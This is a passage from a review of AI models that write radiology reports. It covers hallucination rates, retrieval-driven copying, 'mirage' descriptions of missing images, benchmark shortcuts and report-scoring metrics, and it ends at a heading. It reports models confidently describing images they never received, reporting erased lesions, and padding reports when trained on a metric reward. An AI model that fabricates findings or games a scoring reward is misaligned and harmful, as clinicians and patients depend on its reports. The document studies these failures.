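Lim and colleagues found hallucinations in 5.4–17.4% of reports from four of their models, and in 0.3% from the fifth, AIRead. They counted only information that a single frontal film cannot provide, such as a comparison, a measurement or the patient's history. Von der Stück and colleagues counted any reported finding that was absent from the image, and their overall rate was 74.4%.

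Suppose a film shows a moderate right effusion and a broken left rib. A model that receives nothing else writes:

> Small left pneumothorax. Moderate left pleural effusion, unchanged from the prior study. Discussed with Dr Shaw by telephone.

Three studies would count its errors differently:

| Error | Lim and colleagues | von der Stück and colleagues | Wang and Li, main count |
|---|---|---|---|
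| Pneumothorax that is not there | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effusion on the wrong side | No | Yes | No |
| "Unchanged from the prior study" | Yes | No | No |
| Phone call | Yes | No | No |
| Broken rib left out | No | No | Yes |

The main count in *HalluCXR* does not include the error of placing the effusion on the wrong side, because the program checks only whether the output mentions an effusion. None of the errors in that count are hallucinations under the narrow definition of Lim and colleagues. Under their definition, the report would count as free of hallucination if the model had left out the comparison and the phone call, even with the invented pneumothorax.

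This happens with real reports too. In one of the Seoul cases, MedVersa reported a pneumothorax that did not exist, which Lim and colleagues marked as a false positive. In the same case, Lingshu referred to an earlier scan, which they marked as a hallucination.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) describes an older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Intrinsic ones contradict the source, as the pneumothorax does, and extrinsic ones add something the source does not contain, such as the phone call. The narrow definition covers only the extrinsic kind. The paper's own list of hallucinations is broad enough to include missed findings.

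Definitions explain only part of the gap. The models in Seoul were built for medical images, while most of those with rates above 50% were general-purpose models. Longer outputs are also more likely to contain an error. If each statement is right 95% of the time, a report with ten independent statements has about a 40% chance of at least one mistake.

### Copying from other patients' reports

A popular way to improve a general model is retrieval, in which software finds similar-looking X-rays from other patients and adds their reports to the prompt. *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLaVA-1.5 on 100 films from MIMIC-CXR. For each film, the model wrote one report from the film alone, one with the reports of the three most similar films added, and one with three reports chosen to describe other conditions. The study scored the model's reports with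 clinical F1, which measures how well their findings match those in the radiologist's report.

| What the model received | Clinical F1 | Reports with an unsupported finding that is also in a retrieved report |
|---|---|---|
| Film only | 0.201 | 0% |
| Film and similar patients' reports | 0.402 | 76% |
| Film and mismatched reports | 0.043 | 98% |

Retrieval doubled the score but also put a false finding into three-quarters of the reports. Chance does not explain this, because when Idoko and colleagues compared the film-only reports with retrieved reports the model had never received, only 18% shared an unsupported finding.

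When the prompt included similar patients' reports, the model copied whole passages from them. In 95% of its reports, there were at least eight consecutive words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. The longest copied passage was 70 words long. Copied details included a catheter, a goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland) and a missing right breast. Another patient's mastectomy in the record could seriously mislead a surgeon or oncologist.

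Healthy patients were especially at risk of copied false findings. For 24 of the 28 normal films, the software retrieved at least one abnormal report, because its similarity score depends more on anatomy and on how the film was taken than on disease. Accepting only very similar films would not solve the problem, since the share of reports with copied false findings was 84% in the most similar quarter and 80% in the least similar.

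Filtering by diagnosis worked better, removing 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved reports without losing any useful ones. However, this test used the correct diagnoses, which a hospital would not have in advance. When Idoko and colleagues instead used the model's own film-only report as a guide, the share of real findings covered by the retrieved reports fell from 60% to 16%.

LLaVA-1.5 is a weak general model, and the pool held only 400 films, so a better system might copy less. But Fan and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in a model trained to use retrieved reports. Adding retrieval alone helped the model find more real abnormalities but also raised its hallucination rate from 41.5% to 46.0%. The rate fell to 39.1% only when they added two more components. One weighs the film against the retrieved text for each case, and the other predicts diagnoses separately.

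### Reducing invented content

The most direct remedy for false comparisons is to delete comparisons from the training reports and retrain the model. Li, Liu and colleagues object that this is expensive, that developers must repeat it for every new model, and that the model loses the ability to describe real change even when it has an earlier scan. In a related approach, *RA-RRG* (2025) reduces retrieved reports to key phrases that leave out comparisons before a language model writes the new report. The word "prior" appeared in 0.98% of its reports, compared with 7.70% and 24.31% for two other systems.

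Li, Liu and colleagues propose steering, which changes the model's calculations while it writes and needs no retraining. They start with pairs of reports on the same film, one with references to earlier scans and one without. They run both through the model and subtract the internal vectors to get a direction that represents mentions of an earlier scan. This direction also carries clinical content, because words like "worsening" occur with particular diseases.

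To separate the two, a language model sorts the findings into classes such as "improved", "worsened" and "unchanged". The researchers then calculate the main direction for each class, make these directions perpendicular to one another, and average them. The aim is for the clinical content to cancel out and the habit of comparing to remain. As the model writes, the method shifts each internal vector h away from the resulting direction v and restores its original length:

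h′ = ‖h‖ × (h/‖h‖ + λv) / ‖h/‖h‖ + λv‖, where λ is negative

Steering BiomedGPT reduced sentences with false comparisons from 0.22 to 0.16 per report, and F1 for diagnostic labels rose from 0.224 to 0.321. With a second, smaller model, the automatic version of the method made false comparisons slightly more likely. It had no effect on LLaVA-Med. The researchers attribute this to how LLaVA-Med connects images and text, but it wrote almost no comparisons even without steering, so there was little to remove.

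Steering can also remove useful detail. In one example, BiomedGPT described a moderate-to-large left effusion, a small right one, a severely enlarged heart and pacemaker leads. After steering, it wrote only "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions". Steering removed the false comparison and raised the label score, but the report no longer said that the left effusion was larger, which the radiologist had specifically noted. A hospital could turn steering off whenever an earlier scan is available, which is an advantage over retraining.

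Measurements are easier to check because software can measure the distance itself. *FactCheXcker* does this after the model has written its report, then inserts the corrected measurement.

Another option is to have several models vote. Wang and Li combined their six models in different ways:

| Rule for including a finding | Absent findings wrongly included | Real findings left out |
|---|---|---|
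| Any model reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least three models report it | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| All six models report it | 0% | 85.1% |
| Votes weighted by how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |

When each model's vote was weighted by its record on the finding, the fabrication rate was 5.0%, compared with 32.9% when a single vote was enough. The headline reduction of 84.8% comes from this comparison, but hospitals are unlikely to use the single-vote rule, so the figure does not show how much voting improves on one good model. Weighted voting also dropped more than half of the real findings. Voting is better suited to confirming a suspected finding than to ruling one out.

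Length can serve as a rough warning sign. Flagged outputs in *HalluCXR* averaged 1,297 characters and clean ones 402. A cut-off of 745 characters caught 68.7% of the flagged outputs and gave a false alarm on 10.7% of the clean ones. But yes-or-no answers are shorter and more often right, so much of this difference reflects the type of prompt. Across all prompts, a flagged output was longer than a clean one in 78% of random pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among full descriptions, which are closest to real reports, the figure was 65%.

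Restricting what the language model can draw on may work better than correcting its output afterwards. Lim and colleagues explain that AIRead, which had the lowest hallucination rate in Seoul, first marks suspicious areas and assigns them to 61 categories of finding, then passes the results to its language model. This design may account for the low rate, although nobody has tested it separately. However, AIRead could have trouble with a disease that fits none of the 61 categories.

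### Differences between patients

Errors affect some groups of patients more than others. The best-established evidence is about classifiers, programs that label X-rays but do not write reports. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) cites earlier research in which classifiers were more likely to miss disease in patients who were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes.

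A classifier can rank patients by risk equally well in two groups and still miss more disease in one of them. It scores each film and reports disease when the score is above a fixed threshold. If sick patients in one group tend to get lower scores, more of them fall below the threshold. A model that writes reports has no visible threshold, but it still has to write either "effusion" or "no effusion", so it could also miss more disease in one group.

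*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes differences in the performance of report-writing models by patients' age, sex and race. Several models did worse on White patients, the largest group in MIMIC-CXR, so a shortage of training data can't fully explain the differences. Models can infer a patient's race from an X-ray, and hospitals may image some groups more often with portable machines or from a different angle. A model may learn these associations instead of signs of disease.

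A model can have a small gap between groups because it performs poorly for all of them. Bhosale and colleagues therefore divide a model's average score by 1 plus the gap between its best and worst groups. Suppose one model scores 0.40 for men and 0.36 for women, while another scores 0.20 for both. Their adjusted scores are 0.37 and 0.20, so the better model ranks higher. But the formula depends on the scale of the scores. If the same scores are given out of 100, the adjusted scores are 7.6 and 20, and the worse model ranks higher.

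One remedy is to train a small program to predict a patient's age, sex and race from the model's internal vectors, then adjust the model to make those predictions harder. In tests, this narrowed the gaps between patient groups without lowering average quality. Removing information about age is risky, though, because some findings, such as calcium in the aorta, matter more in younger patients.

*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), by contrast, found no statistically significant gaps in report quality by sex, age or race. Women and men scored almost the same overall (1.01 and 1.02). But White women scored 1.13 and non-White women 0.92, a gap large enough to matter if it is real. Lim and colleagues also found that their models ranked similarly across sexes and age groups, but any one model could still make more errors for some groups than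 for others.

Stating a patient's race or sex can change a model's answer. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published teaching cases, presenting each case with eight combinations of race and sex. The models gave 123,552 answers in total. With a basic prompt, ten differences in accuracy were statistically significant, and Black patients were the disadvantaged group in four of them. An even split among the four racial groups would give two or three each, so this is weak evidence that Black patients fare worst. With a prompt to reason step by step, none of the differences was significant.

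## Answers that do not depend on the image

A model can answer a question about a medical image correctly without using the image. For example, a question might describe a young man with years of back pain, morning stiffness and a positive blood test for HLA-B27, a genetic marker, and ask what his X-ray shows. These details alone suggest ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Shorter questions contain clues too. "Which rib is broken?" reveals that a rib is broken, and in a multiple-choice question some options are more likely than others. The question and its answer may also have been in the model's training data, because most benchmarks (the standard question sets that developers use to compare models) are public.

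These clues make benchmark scores hard to interpret. If a model scores 65% with the images and 45% without them, the images account for only 20 points. Someone who sees only the 65% will credit all of it to the model's ability to read scans.

### Describing images that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, on subjects from chest X-rays to car number plates, and sent them to frontier models with no image attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, should have pointed out that the image was missing, but on average they confidently described one more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such a description a mirage.

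GPT-5, asked to interpret a chest X-ray, wrote findings and an impression and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro, asked to check an MRI scan for a stroke, reported a large one and named the artery involved. Asked about a microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle.

Models described the missing image more often when the prompt included a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, and most then did so 90–100% of the time. GPT-5 graded the answers, counting each as a mirage unless the answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Refusals for other reasons, such as a policy against giving diagnoses, could therefore have raised the rate.

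The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image without supplying any, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered normal results and refusals. This result comes from a single model, and the prompt may have encouraged diagnoses of disease by stating that one image was attached and asking for a final diagnosis. GPT-5's description of a missing chest X-ray as normal shows that mirages can also be falsely reassuring.

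### The mirage score

The mirage score measures how much of a model's benchmark accuracy survives when the images are gone:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 877 (43.9%) of the 2,000 image questions in MedXpertQA without the images and 65.5% with them. Its mirage score is 43.9 ÷ 65.5, or 67%.

Asadi and colleagues calculated the score for four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept about 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. The researchers also report that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. Their figures for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA do not fit this claim, because the model scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them,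 a gain of 39.9 points.

Lucky guesses inflate the mirage score. MedXpertQA questions have five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's results lowers its mirage score from 67% to 52%, which is still high.

Correcting for guessing matters more for yes-or-no questions. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven open models on three medical benchmarks. The models averaged 76.2% accuracy with the right image and 54.4% with none, which gives a mirage score (accuracy without the image divided by accuracy with it) of 71%. Guessing would get about 50%, and subtracting that from both accuracies lowers the score to 17%.

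### Beating radiologists without X-rays

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without access to the X-rays. Asadi and colleagues then trained a text-only version of Qwen 2.5 on 100,000 of these questions. The model has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On test questions held out from training, it outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described features of X-rays it never received.

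Since the model could not see the X-rays, the questions must contain clues to the answers. The wrong options are probably one source. GPT-4o could take the right answers from real reports but had to make up the wrong ones, so the two may differ in subtle ways. Radiologists reviewed samples of the questions and found faults, such as multiple right answers, which Pal and colleagues tried to correct. But someone reading questions one at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across thousands of them.

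The result does not show that a text model can replace a radiologist. ReXVQA compared AI models with three residents, doctors still training in radiology, who answered questions on 200 cases. The best resident scored 77.3%. Unlike the text model, the residents had not been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. MedGemma scored 83.8% on those cases, which Pal and colleagues presented as a milestone for AI. The text-only result undermines that claim too, because MedGemma may have picked up some of the same clues.

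Benchmark designers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. The model was less accurate on all three than when they left out the image without telling it. This check therefore misses some questions that a model can answer from the text. They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns more when it behaves as though it has an image, but they did not test this directly. Their guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which may have affected the answers.

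### Cleaning a benchmark with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark:

1. Give every model all the questions without the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training questions, then remove whatever else it can answer.
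4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

B-Clean, run with three models and without its optional step, kept 514 of MedXpertQA's 2,000 questions and 240 of the 1,042 in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. On the remaining MedXpertQA questions, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1% for GPT-5.1 and from 77.8% to 52.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks tested.

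B-Clean also removes many sound questions. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on about 49% of them, and B-Clean would discard those. It also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures of ability. The scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

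### Whether models ignore the images they receive

A high mirage score shows that a benchmark is weak, but not that a model ignores an image when it has one. A doctor who can diagnose ankylosing spondylitis from the history will still look at the X-ray. To find out whether a model uses the image, researchers have to change the image and keep the text the same.

| Image supplied | Model that ignores images | Model that uses images |
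|---|---|---|
| Blank, or none | Gives the same answers | Declines, or becomes less accurate |
| Another patient's | Gives the same answers | Becomes less accurate |
| One that supports a different option | Keeps the old answer, now wrong | Switches to the new answer |
| The original with the finding erased | Still reports the finding | Stops reporting it |

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested models with and without images on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians had agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Guessing would score 20%. Much of its advantage over guessing without the images came from the answer options. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4%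 without images because it usually refused to answer, which the scoring counted as an error even though it was the right response.

For 40 other questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored at most 16.7%, so GPT-5 must have changed its answer to match the new image in at least 35% of cases. In one example, the original image showed dermatomyositis, a disease of the skin and muscles. GPT-5 changed its answer when the new image showed endocarditis or lichen planus, but not when it showed porphyria. Gu and colleagues interpret the fall in accuracy as a sign that models rely on learned associations instead of interpreting the image, but some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

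Wu and colleagues found that their models relied heavily on the image for yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.0% with a black image and to 56.0% with a randomly chosen medical image. But the models assigned their chosen answers an average probability of 90% when the image was wrong, compared with 87% when it was right.

In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced images with similar-looking ones. This lowered the accuracy of four open models by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48–61 points on general ones. Part of this difference may come from how they chose the replacements. They looked for images paired with questions that had different answers, but a new image could still support the original answer. For example, two chest X-rays can both show a normal heart even if one is paired with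 a question about a rib.

In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested whether four open models use electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict admission to intensive care. They gave the models each emergency patient's record with the patient's own ECG, an ECG from a patient with a different outcome, or no ECG. No model predicted admission better with the patient's own ECG than with the other patient's. Qwen3.5-4B scored between 52% and 54% in all three conditions, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

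Training Qwen3.5-4B on the task raised its score to 74.7% with the right ECG, but it did just as well with no ECG. A version trained with a reward for distinguishing the patient's own ECG from someone else's scored only 70.6% with the right ECG, but fell to 54.1% with the wrong one. The more accurate model made almost no use of the ECG, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a model uses an image.

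Researchers can also remove the text and keep the image. Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026), in *Performance of multimodal large language models*, removed the clinical context from 208 medical school questions on pathology, radiology and surgical anatomy. They counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right three times. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 75.5%, Gemini 2.5 59.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.8% and Grok 4 34.6%. Even on questions without answer options, ChatGPT scored 67.8%. Scoring that high without using the images would be hard, although the researchers did not run the questions without them.

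The most recent models still sometimes report findings that have been erased from the image. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, used software to erase the lesion from 219 images and fill the gap with matching tissue. Nine frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported 41–62% of the erased lesions. As a control, Gurram left the lesion intact and made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image. All nine models denied the lesion or asked for a referral more often when it was erased than after the control edit, so they were using the images to some extent.

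Some of the erased lesions may have left visible traces. Two trainee doctors read a sample of the images without knowing which had been edited, and they saw a finding in 55% of their readings of images with erased lesions. The evidence from colonoscopy is stronger because the doctors' readings suggested that the erasures had worked. The frontier models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

### When the history and the image disagree

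Using the patient's history is good medical practice, and it helped Gemini and Claude recognise the cancer deposits in the Harrison.Rad comparison. But a misleading history may lead a model to disregard what the image shows.

*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten chatbots on low back pain. On written questions, 88.4% of the chatbots' 1,816 recommendations were accurate. The study then tested them on five imaging cases. In three, the chatbots had to interpret CT or MRI slices with little accompanying text, and they averaged 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 4. In the other two, the history conflicted with the image, and they averaged 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5.

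In one of the conflicting cases, the chatbots used a positive HLA-B27 test to reach the correct main diagnosis, ankylosing spondylitis. Across the two cases, they tended to miss or misjudge secondary diagnoses that depended on the images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were diagnosing from the text and describing the image to match it. They warn that a patient who describes a muscle strain and uploads a scan of a broken vertebra might receive advice only about the strain.

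Two conflicting cases are too few to show how often this happens. The higher average is hard to compare with the lower one because the scales differ, and the second scale gives credit for a diagnosis that the text supplies. The researchers did not repeat the cases without the images, so the chatbots may have tried to use the images and failed to see the abnormality. Their poor results on the image-only cases make this plausible. A stronger test would pair each scan with several histories and each history with several scans.

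The chatbots also included a disclaimer, such as advice to consult a doctor, less often when they interpreted images (28% of answers) than when they answered written questions (82.8%).

### Failed uploads and how to catch them

The image may never reach the model because a patient's phone loses its connection, or because hospital software drops the file and passes on only the question. If the model then reports a normal chest X-ray, a reader cannot tell from the text that no X-ray arrived. A radiologist who checks the draft against the images would probably notice, but without that check, a patient with a pneumothorax could go home untreated.

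Asadi and colleagues found that models noticed missing images more often in consumer chat apps than through the APIs that other software uses. But adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the question largely removed the apps' advantage. Hospital software that automatically adds a similar line could make models more likely to overlook a missing image.

The simplest safeguard is to have the software confirm that an image has arrived before running the model. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a system that also checks whether the image is blank or unrelated to the question. In one example, a model was asked where a large mass came from and answered "pituitary gland" whether it received a related image, an unrelated one or a blank one. The system recognised the blank image because its pixels did not vary. Unrelated images are harder to detect, and the model classed the unrelated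 one as related. Another patient's chest X-ray could pass both checks, so the software should also compare the patient's details in the image file with those in the request.

Another safeguard is to run the model again without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats an answer as suspect if it stays much the same. The answers can also match for a harmless reason, such as when the history and the X-ray both point to ankylosing spondylitis. Asadi and colleagues cite a companion study of heart images in which a coordinating program made such comparisons and reduced the mirage rate to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

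For reports, *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes checking each phrase separately. Software finds the part of the image that a phrase describes, disrupts that part and runs the model again. If "left pleural effusion" still appears in the report after the base of the left lung is disrupted, the model probably did not base the phrase on that area. The method needs no reference report, but it requires running the model again for each phrase.

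Giving a model the option to decline does not reliably stop it from answering when the image is too degraded to help. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) took images that MedGemma had interpreted correctly and confidently, then blurred them or added noise in steps until they were black. At the point where MedGemma did no better than a program that always gives the same answer, it still chose to answer in 16–100% of cases, depending on the image set and the type of damage.

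Developers can also train models to respond to missing evidence. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) does this with blank and mismatched images. Gurram trained a small model on images with erased lesions, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions in the main test. But on X-rays from a new source, it missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax. Gurram traced the failure partly to the first stage of training, which included only four images with a pneumothorax. After retraining with more examples, the model found 53 of 100 cases.

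## Scoring generated reports by computer

Checking reports by hand is slow. In the ReXrank Challenge, a competition between models that write chest X-ray reports, 24 models each reported on 10,000 examinations. A radiologist who spent two minutes on each of the 240,000 reports would need 8,000 hours, about four years of full-time work. Developers also need scores during training. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* describes how Microsoft trained its model UniRG-CXR, which wrote 16 versions of each report for software to score.

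Researchers therefore rely on automatic metrics. Most of these compare the generated report with a reference, usually the original radiologist's report, and calculate a score without using the image.

### Comparing words, labels and terms

BLEU, one of the oldest metrics, came from machine translation. BLEU-2, the version most often used for radiology reports, combines two fractions. The first, p₁, is the share of the generated report's words that also appear in the reference. The second, p₂, is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words.

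BLEU-2 = b × √(p₁ × p₂)

The factor b lowers the score if the generated report is shorter than the reference, and is 1 otherwise. BLEU treats all words alike, so dropping the "no" from "no pneumothorax" lowers the score about as much as dropping a "the". BERTScore, a related metric, compares vectors that represent the words' meanings. It gives credit for synonyms, but words such as "left" and "right" also tend to have similar vectors.

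CheXbert F1 ignores wording. A program called CheXbert reads each report and marks which of 14 labels apply, such as pneumothorax or pleural effusion. The metric then counts the labels that apply to both reports (true positives, TP), only to the generated one (false positives, FP) and only to the reference (false negatives, FN):

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

The result runs from 0 to 1. CheXbert F1 misses errors of side and size, as well as any disease that has no label.

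Averaging can also hide failures. Suppose a model detects 90 of 100 effusions but none of five pneumothoraces, and raises no false alarms. Pooling the counts for both conditions before calculating F1 (micro-averaging) gives 0.92. Calculating F1 for each condition and then taking the mean (macro-averaging) gives 0.47. *Ran Score* (2026) macro-averages over 21 findings so that missing a rare one lowers the score more. The averaging method is not always reported. *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (2026) lists F1 results for MIMIC-CXR and marks the method as unclear for some models.

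The choice of labels also affects the score. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed earlier work in using only five of the 14 labels. Pneumothorax is not one of the five, so a model could miss every pneumothorax without lowering its score.

RadGraph F1 captures more detail. Software extracts the clinical terms from each report and the links between them, such as "left" being the location of an effusion, and then applies the F1 formula to them. Naming the wrong side lowers the score, but only as one mismatch among many, and harmless rewording lowers it too. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of reports that received a low RadGraph F1 score partly because the outline of the heart was "normal" in one and within the "acceptable range" in the other.

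RadCliQ is a fitted formula that combines several of these metrics, including BERTScore and RadGraph F1, to predict how many errors radiologists would count in a report. Lower scores are better, so leaderboards usually show 1/RadCliQ. The formula cannot detect an error that all of its component metrics miss.

### Language models as judges

Newer metrics give both reports to a language model and ask it to find the differences. For GREEN, the language model counts the findings that match and the clinically significant errors, in six categories:

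GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

The GREEN score is 0 if no findings match. It gives all significant errors the same weight, whether the model missed a nodule or a life-threatening pneumothorax. Normal findings count as matches, which makes the score easier to inflate. *RadMatch* cites a project that used GREEN as a training reward and produced reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition.

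FineRadScore has a language model correct the generated report line by line and grade how serious each correction is. Baharoon and colleagues object that the model grades the corrections without rules from clinicians. Their metric, CRIMSON, supplies such rules, along with the patient's age and the indication. It uses the severity weights described earlier, from 1 for urgent findings to 0 for benign ones. A correct finding earns its full weight w, but one with a significant error in a detail such as the side earns only w × w/(w + 0.5).

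CRIMSON = (credit earned − weight of false findings) ÷ total weight of the reference's findings

A further step keeps negative scores above −1. On an abnormal film, a report that describes a normal chest scores 0, so a negative score means the model's report is worse than that. CRIMSON leaves normal findings out of the score because radiologists differ in how many they mention. So it cannot penalise a report for omitting "no pulmonary embolism", even when the doctor ordered the scan to look for one.

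RadMatch includes such negatives. It uses a language model to extract the findings from each report and match those that describe the same thing. Fixed rules and the language model then grade the differences in ten attributes, including side, size and certainty. The main result is the number of significant errors, and the software stores the pair of findings behind each error so that people can check it. Radiologists who did so for 60 examinations confirmed 93.6% of the errors, but they agreed with only 75 of the 100 that RadMatch had rated significant and downgraded the rest. Simply asking the same language model how many significant errors a report contains gave results that agreed with radiologists about as well, so the main benefit of the longer procedure is that people can audit it.

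### A pneumothorax on the wrong side

Suppose a radiologist writes this reference report:

> Large left pneumothorax. Moderate right pleural effusion. Nodule in the right upper lobe. Feeding tube in good position.

Model A writes the same report, except that it begins "Large right pneumothorax". A doctor who relied on it could put a chest drain into the wrong side. Model B gets everything right in different words:

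> There is a large pneumothorax on the left. A moderate amount of fluid surrounds the right lung. The right upper lobe contains a nodule. The feeding tube is well positioned.

Model A's report shares 17 of its 18 words and 15 of its 17 word pairs with the reference, so its BLEU-2 score is √(17/18 × 15/17), or 0.91. Model B's shares 12 of its 30 words and 4 of its 29 pairs, and scores 0.23. The other scores below assume that each program interprets both reports correctly.

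| Metric | Model A (wrong side) | Model B (reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| CheXbert F1 | 1 | 1 |
| GREEN | 0.75 | 1 |
| CRIMSON | 0.85 | 1 |
| Significant errors | 1 | 0 |

BLEU-2 ranks the dangerous report far above the correct one, and CheXbert F1 gives both the same score. GREEN, CRIMSON and the error count rank the reports correctly.

CRIMSON's 0.85 still looks high for a report that could lead a clinician to put a drain into a healthy lung. If Model A had named the correct side but missed the nodule, it would have scored lower, at 0.78. Baharoon and colleagues give partial credit because a report that names the right abnormality directs the radiologist's attention to it, even if a detail is wrong. That makes sense for a draft report. If nobody reviews the report, nobody will notice the wrong side, and that error could do more immediate harm than the missed nodule.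 A count of significant errors does not depend on the choice to give partial credit, and it comes with a description of what went wrong.

Banerjee and colleagues found a similar case with a report from an Australian hospital. GPT-4 had rewritten the report with errors, including moving a neck catheter, a chest drain and an area of collapsed lung to the opposite side and adding a nonexistent pneumothorax. An expert counted six errors in the rewritten report, but its BLEU-2 score was 0.42, compared with an average of 0.23 for that hospital.

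### Checking the metrics against radiologists

The usual test of a metric is ReXVal, a set of 50 chest X-ray examinations from MIMIC-CXR. Each comes with the radiologist's report and four others to compare with it. These four are real reports on other patients, not model outputs, and each was chosen because it scored well on one of four older metrics. Six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 comparison reports.

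Researchers measure agreement with Kendall's τ. Ties aside, this is the share of report pairs that the metric and the radiologists rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Perfect agreement gives 1, and no relationship gives 0. Baharoon and colleagues calculated τ for significant errors separately for each of the four groups of 50 reports:

| Metric | Lowest and highest τ |
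|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.13–0.52 |
| CheXbert | 0.18–0.46 |
| RadGraph | 0.41–0.64 |
| RadCliQ | 0.12–0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.62–0.70 |
| CRIMSON | 0.61–0.71 |
| GREEN, error count only | 0.71–0.80 |
| CRIMSON, weighted error count only | 0.77–0.80 |

The language-model metrics clearly agree better with radiologists than the older ones do. The choice between GREEN and CRIMSON is less clear, because each was ahead in two of the four groups. For both, a plain or weighted count of errors did better than the final score. RadCliQ's poor result is surprising, since its developers had fitted it to radiologists' error counts.

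CRIMSON also ranked reports correctly in all 30 cases of a test called RadJudge, compared with 10 for GREEN and 4 for BLEU. This is weaker evidence because CRIMSON's designers also wrote the test, and its cases illustrate the principles behind the metric.

RadMatch reached a τ of 0.79 on ReXVal, close to the 0.81 between radiologists. These figures pool reports on different patients, which makes agreement easier. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) found that report length alone has a pooled τ of 0.55 with the radiologists' error counts. A metric could therefore score quite well without assessing medical content.

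CT reports are longer and contain more measurements. RadMatch's developers tested metrics on them using the benchmark of planted errors described earlier. It has three versions of each of 100 chest and abdominal CT reports, with up to seven planted errors per version. Two of the four radiologists read each version.

| Agreement with radiologists on CT (τ) | Significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|
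| RadMatch | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| CRIMSON | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Another radiologist | 0.40 | 0.69 |

RadMatch agreed with the radiologists about significant errors about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other. This is a low standard, because the radiologists often disagreed about which errors would change a patient's care. They agreed much better about which errors existed, and RadMatch's agreement with them on that question was well below their agreement with each other. CRIMSON was at a disadvantage because its rules are for chest X-rays.

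RadMatch performed similarly with most of the language models its developers tried. Seven of the eight, including open models and GPT-6 Astra, had a τ between 0.40 and 0.48 on significant errors in CT reports, while the small MedGemma 1.5 had 0.17. A hospital could therefore run the metric with an open model on its own computers, without sending patients' reports elsewhere.

### Scoring without a reference report

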